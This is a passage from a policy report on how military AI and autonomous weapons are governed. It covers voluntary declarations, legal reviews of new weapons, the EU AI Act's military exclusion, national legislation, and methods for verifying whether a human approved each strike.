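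The United States launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, which 58 states had endorsed by late 2024. Russia and China have not endorsed it. The endorsing states promise to test systems throughout their use, train staff to resist automation bias and make it possible to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first version also included a commitment to human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the revised version of November 2023 left that out.

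These documents contain sensible engineering advice. For instance, a promise to train staff against automation bias addresses a weakness that a ban on autonomous weapons would not. But nobody checks whether governments keep these promises, and the falling number of signatures suggests that voluntary norms are less likely to gradually become law.

### Legal reviews of new weapons

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires each member to determine whether a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states have joined it. The United States and Israel have not, but the Pentagon reviews weapons under its own policy.

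Lawyers can complete the review of an ordinary shell by examining its design and blast. To review a weapon that selects targets, they need to know how often it makes mistakes, in what surroundings, and how its users will limit it. They also have to review it again when engineers retrain the model. States need not publish their conclusions, and only a minority have said publicly how they conduct such reviews. Switzerland is funding the development of standard methods and test protocols, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Conventional weapons*. These would make reviews easier to compare between countries.

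Anyone who argues that existing law is enough should want these reviews to be much stronger, because they are the main stage at which that law affects an engineer's design. A government could publish its review method without revealing how a weapon works.

### The European Union's exclusion

The EU's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by private companies or armed forces. The Act's stated reasons are that national security is the responsibility of each member state and that international law is the better framework for weapons.

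The Act's military exemption covers only systems supplied or used exclusively for military purposes. A company that sells a target-recognition system only to armies is outside the Act, but if a police force starts using the same system to search for suspects, the Act applies to that use. A company that sells one product to both hospitals and armies must make it comply, so some military users will receive software that meets civilian rules. The Act does not govern how armies then use that software.

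Because of the exclusion, Europe's most detailed AI law does not cover the uses most likely to kill someone. National parliaments could regulate these uses, but the EU has not required them to.

### Rules for decision-support software

Most weapons rules also leave out decision-support software such as Maven.

| Rules | Binding? | Cover decision-support systems? |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of war | Yes | Yes, when they contribute to an attack |
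| CCW talks on autonomous weapons | Not decided | No, if a person makes the selection |
| Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons | No | Not their main subject |
| REAIM documents | No | Yes |
| Political Declaration | No | Yes |
| Weapons reviews | Yes, for treaty members | Lawyers disagree |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Not if exclusively military |

A separate UN General Assembly resolution on military AI, passed in December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, covers uses beyond weapons, but it only asked for views and a report. The disagreement about weapons reviews is about whether targeting software counts as a "means or method of warfare". It should if officers rely on it to choose targets, because a wrong recommendation can lead to as many deaths as a faulty fuse.

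Even a strong CCW protocol would probably not have applied to the strike on the school in Minab, because commanders approved the target. A rule requiring armed forces to recheck old entries before an attack would have been more relevant.

### National legislation

A national legislature could write such a rule without waiting for other countries. It could also require logs that show which strikes used AI, or put limits on autonomous weapons into law so that those limits no longer depend on a supplier's contract. Courts and auditors can enforce national law, and a defence secretary cannot rewrite it in 90 days.

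Legislatures have mostly taken smaller steps. Belgium's parliament passed a resolution in 2018 asking the government to support an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons and to keep them out of the Belgian armed forces. In 2023, members of the US Congress introduced a bill to stop AI from launching nuclear weapons without human control. A US defence law passed in 2024 helps Congress supervise lethal autonomous weapons but does not ban them. It requires the Pentagon to report annually to Congress, until the end of 2029, on the ones it approves and deploys.

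The usual objection to national rules is that they restrain only the country that adopts them. This is a serious objection to a unilateral ban on autonomous drones, but a much weaker one to a duty to log decisions or verify buildings, which would take some staff time and give an enemy little advantage.

### Could anyone check compliance?

Inspectors can count missile silos in satellite images but not autonomous drones, because a drone that waits for its pilot to confirm a target can have the same camera, processor and warhead as one that doesn't. The difference may be one setting, "confirmation required", which a technician can change in seconds after the inspectors leave.

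Battlefield evidence only partly shows whether a person or software chose a target. If a drone hits a moving truck deep inside a jammed area, software probably guided it at the end, but an observer cannot tell whether a pilot had chosen the truck before losing contact. Investigators can take apart a captured drone, as Ukraine did with Russia's V2U, and learn what it can do, but they may not learn which mode its operators used.

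Checking a drone for a model that recognises people would also not show whether it is designed to attack them. A drone needs that ability to target soldiers, but also to hold its fire when civilians are near.

Inspectors could compare a weapon's software with an approved version using a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the software. A match would prove that the approved version was present on the day of the inspection. To prove that the weapon always ran it, designers would need tamper-resistant hardware that blocks other software, and states would have to trust hardware built by a rival.

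In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a different approach, in which states keep records of the human decision behind each attack. A state would deposit the hash of each record at the time and keep the record secret. If someone later questioned an attack, the state would have to produce a record that matched the hash, so it could not invent one afterwards. If the records were accurate, a random check of a few hundred would probably reveal a violation even when only 1% of attacks broke the rule.

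The records might be misleading, however. Software could generate a false approval at the moment of attack, or an officer could press a button every two seconds without looking. Few governments would open such records to inspectors during a war. The method would work better for investigating a suspected violation afterwards, or for checking an army's own units.

A treaty can work despite weak verification. The ban on blinding lasers has no inspectors, and states have largely respected it. But the 1972 ban on biological weapons had none either, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme. Armies had little need for blinding lasers, while a drone that survives jamming could decide a battle, so states would be much more tempted to cheat. Negotiators could reduce that temptation by focusing on what outsiders can observe, such as mines that attack people or munitions that loiter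 over cities for days, and leaving the confirmation setting to national law and military discipline.
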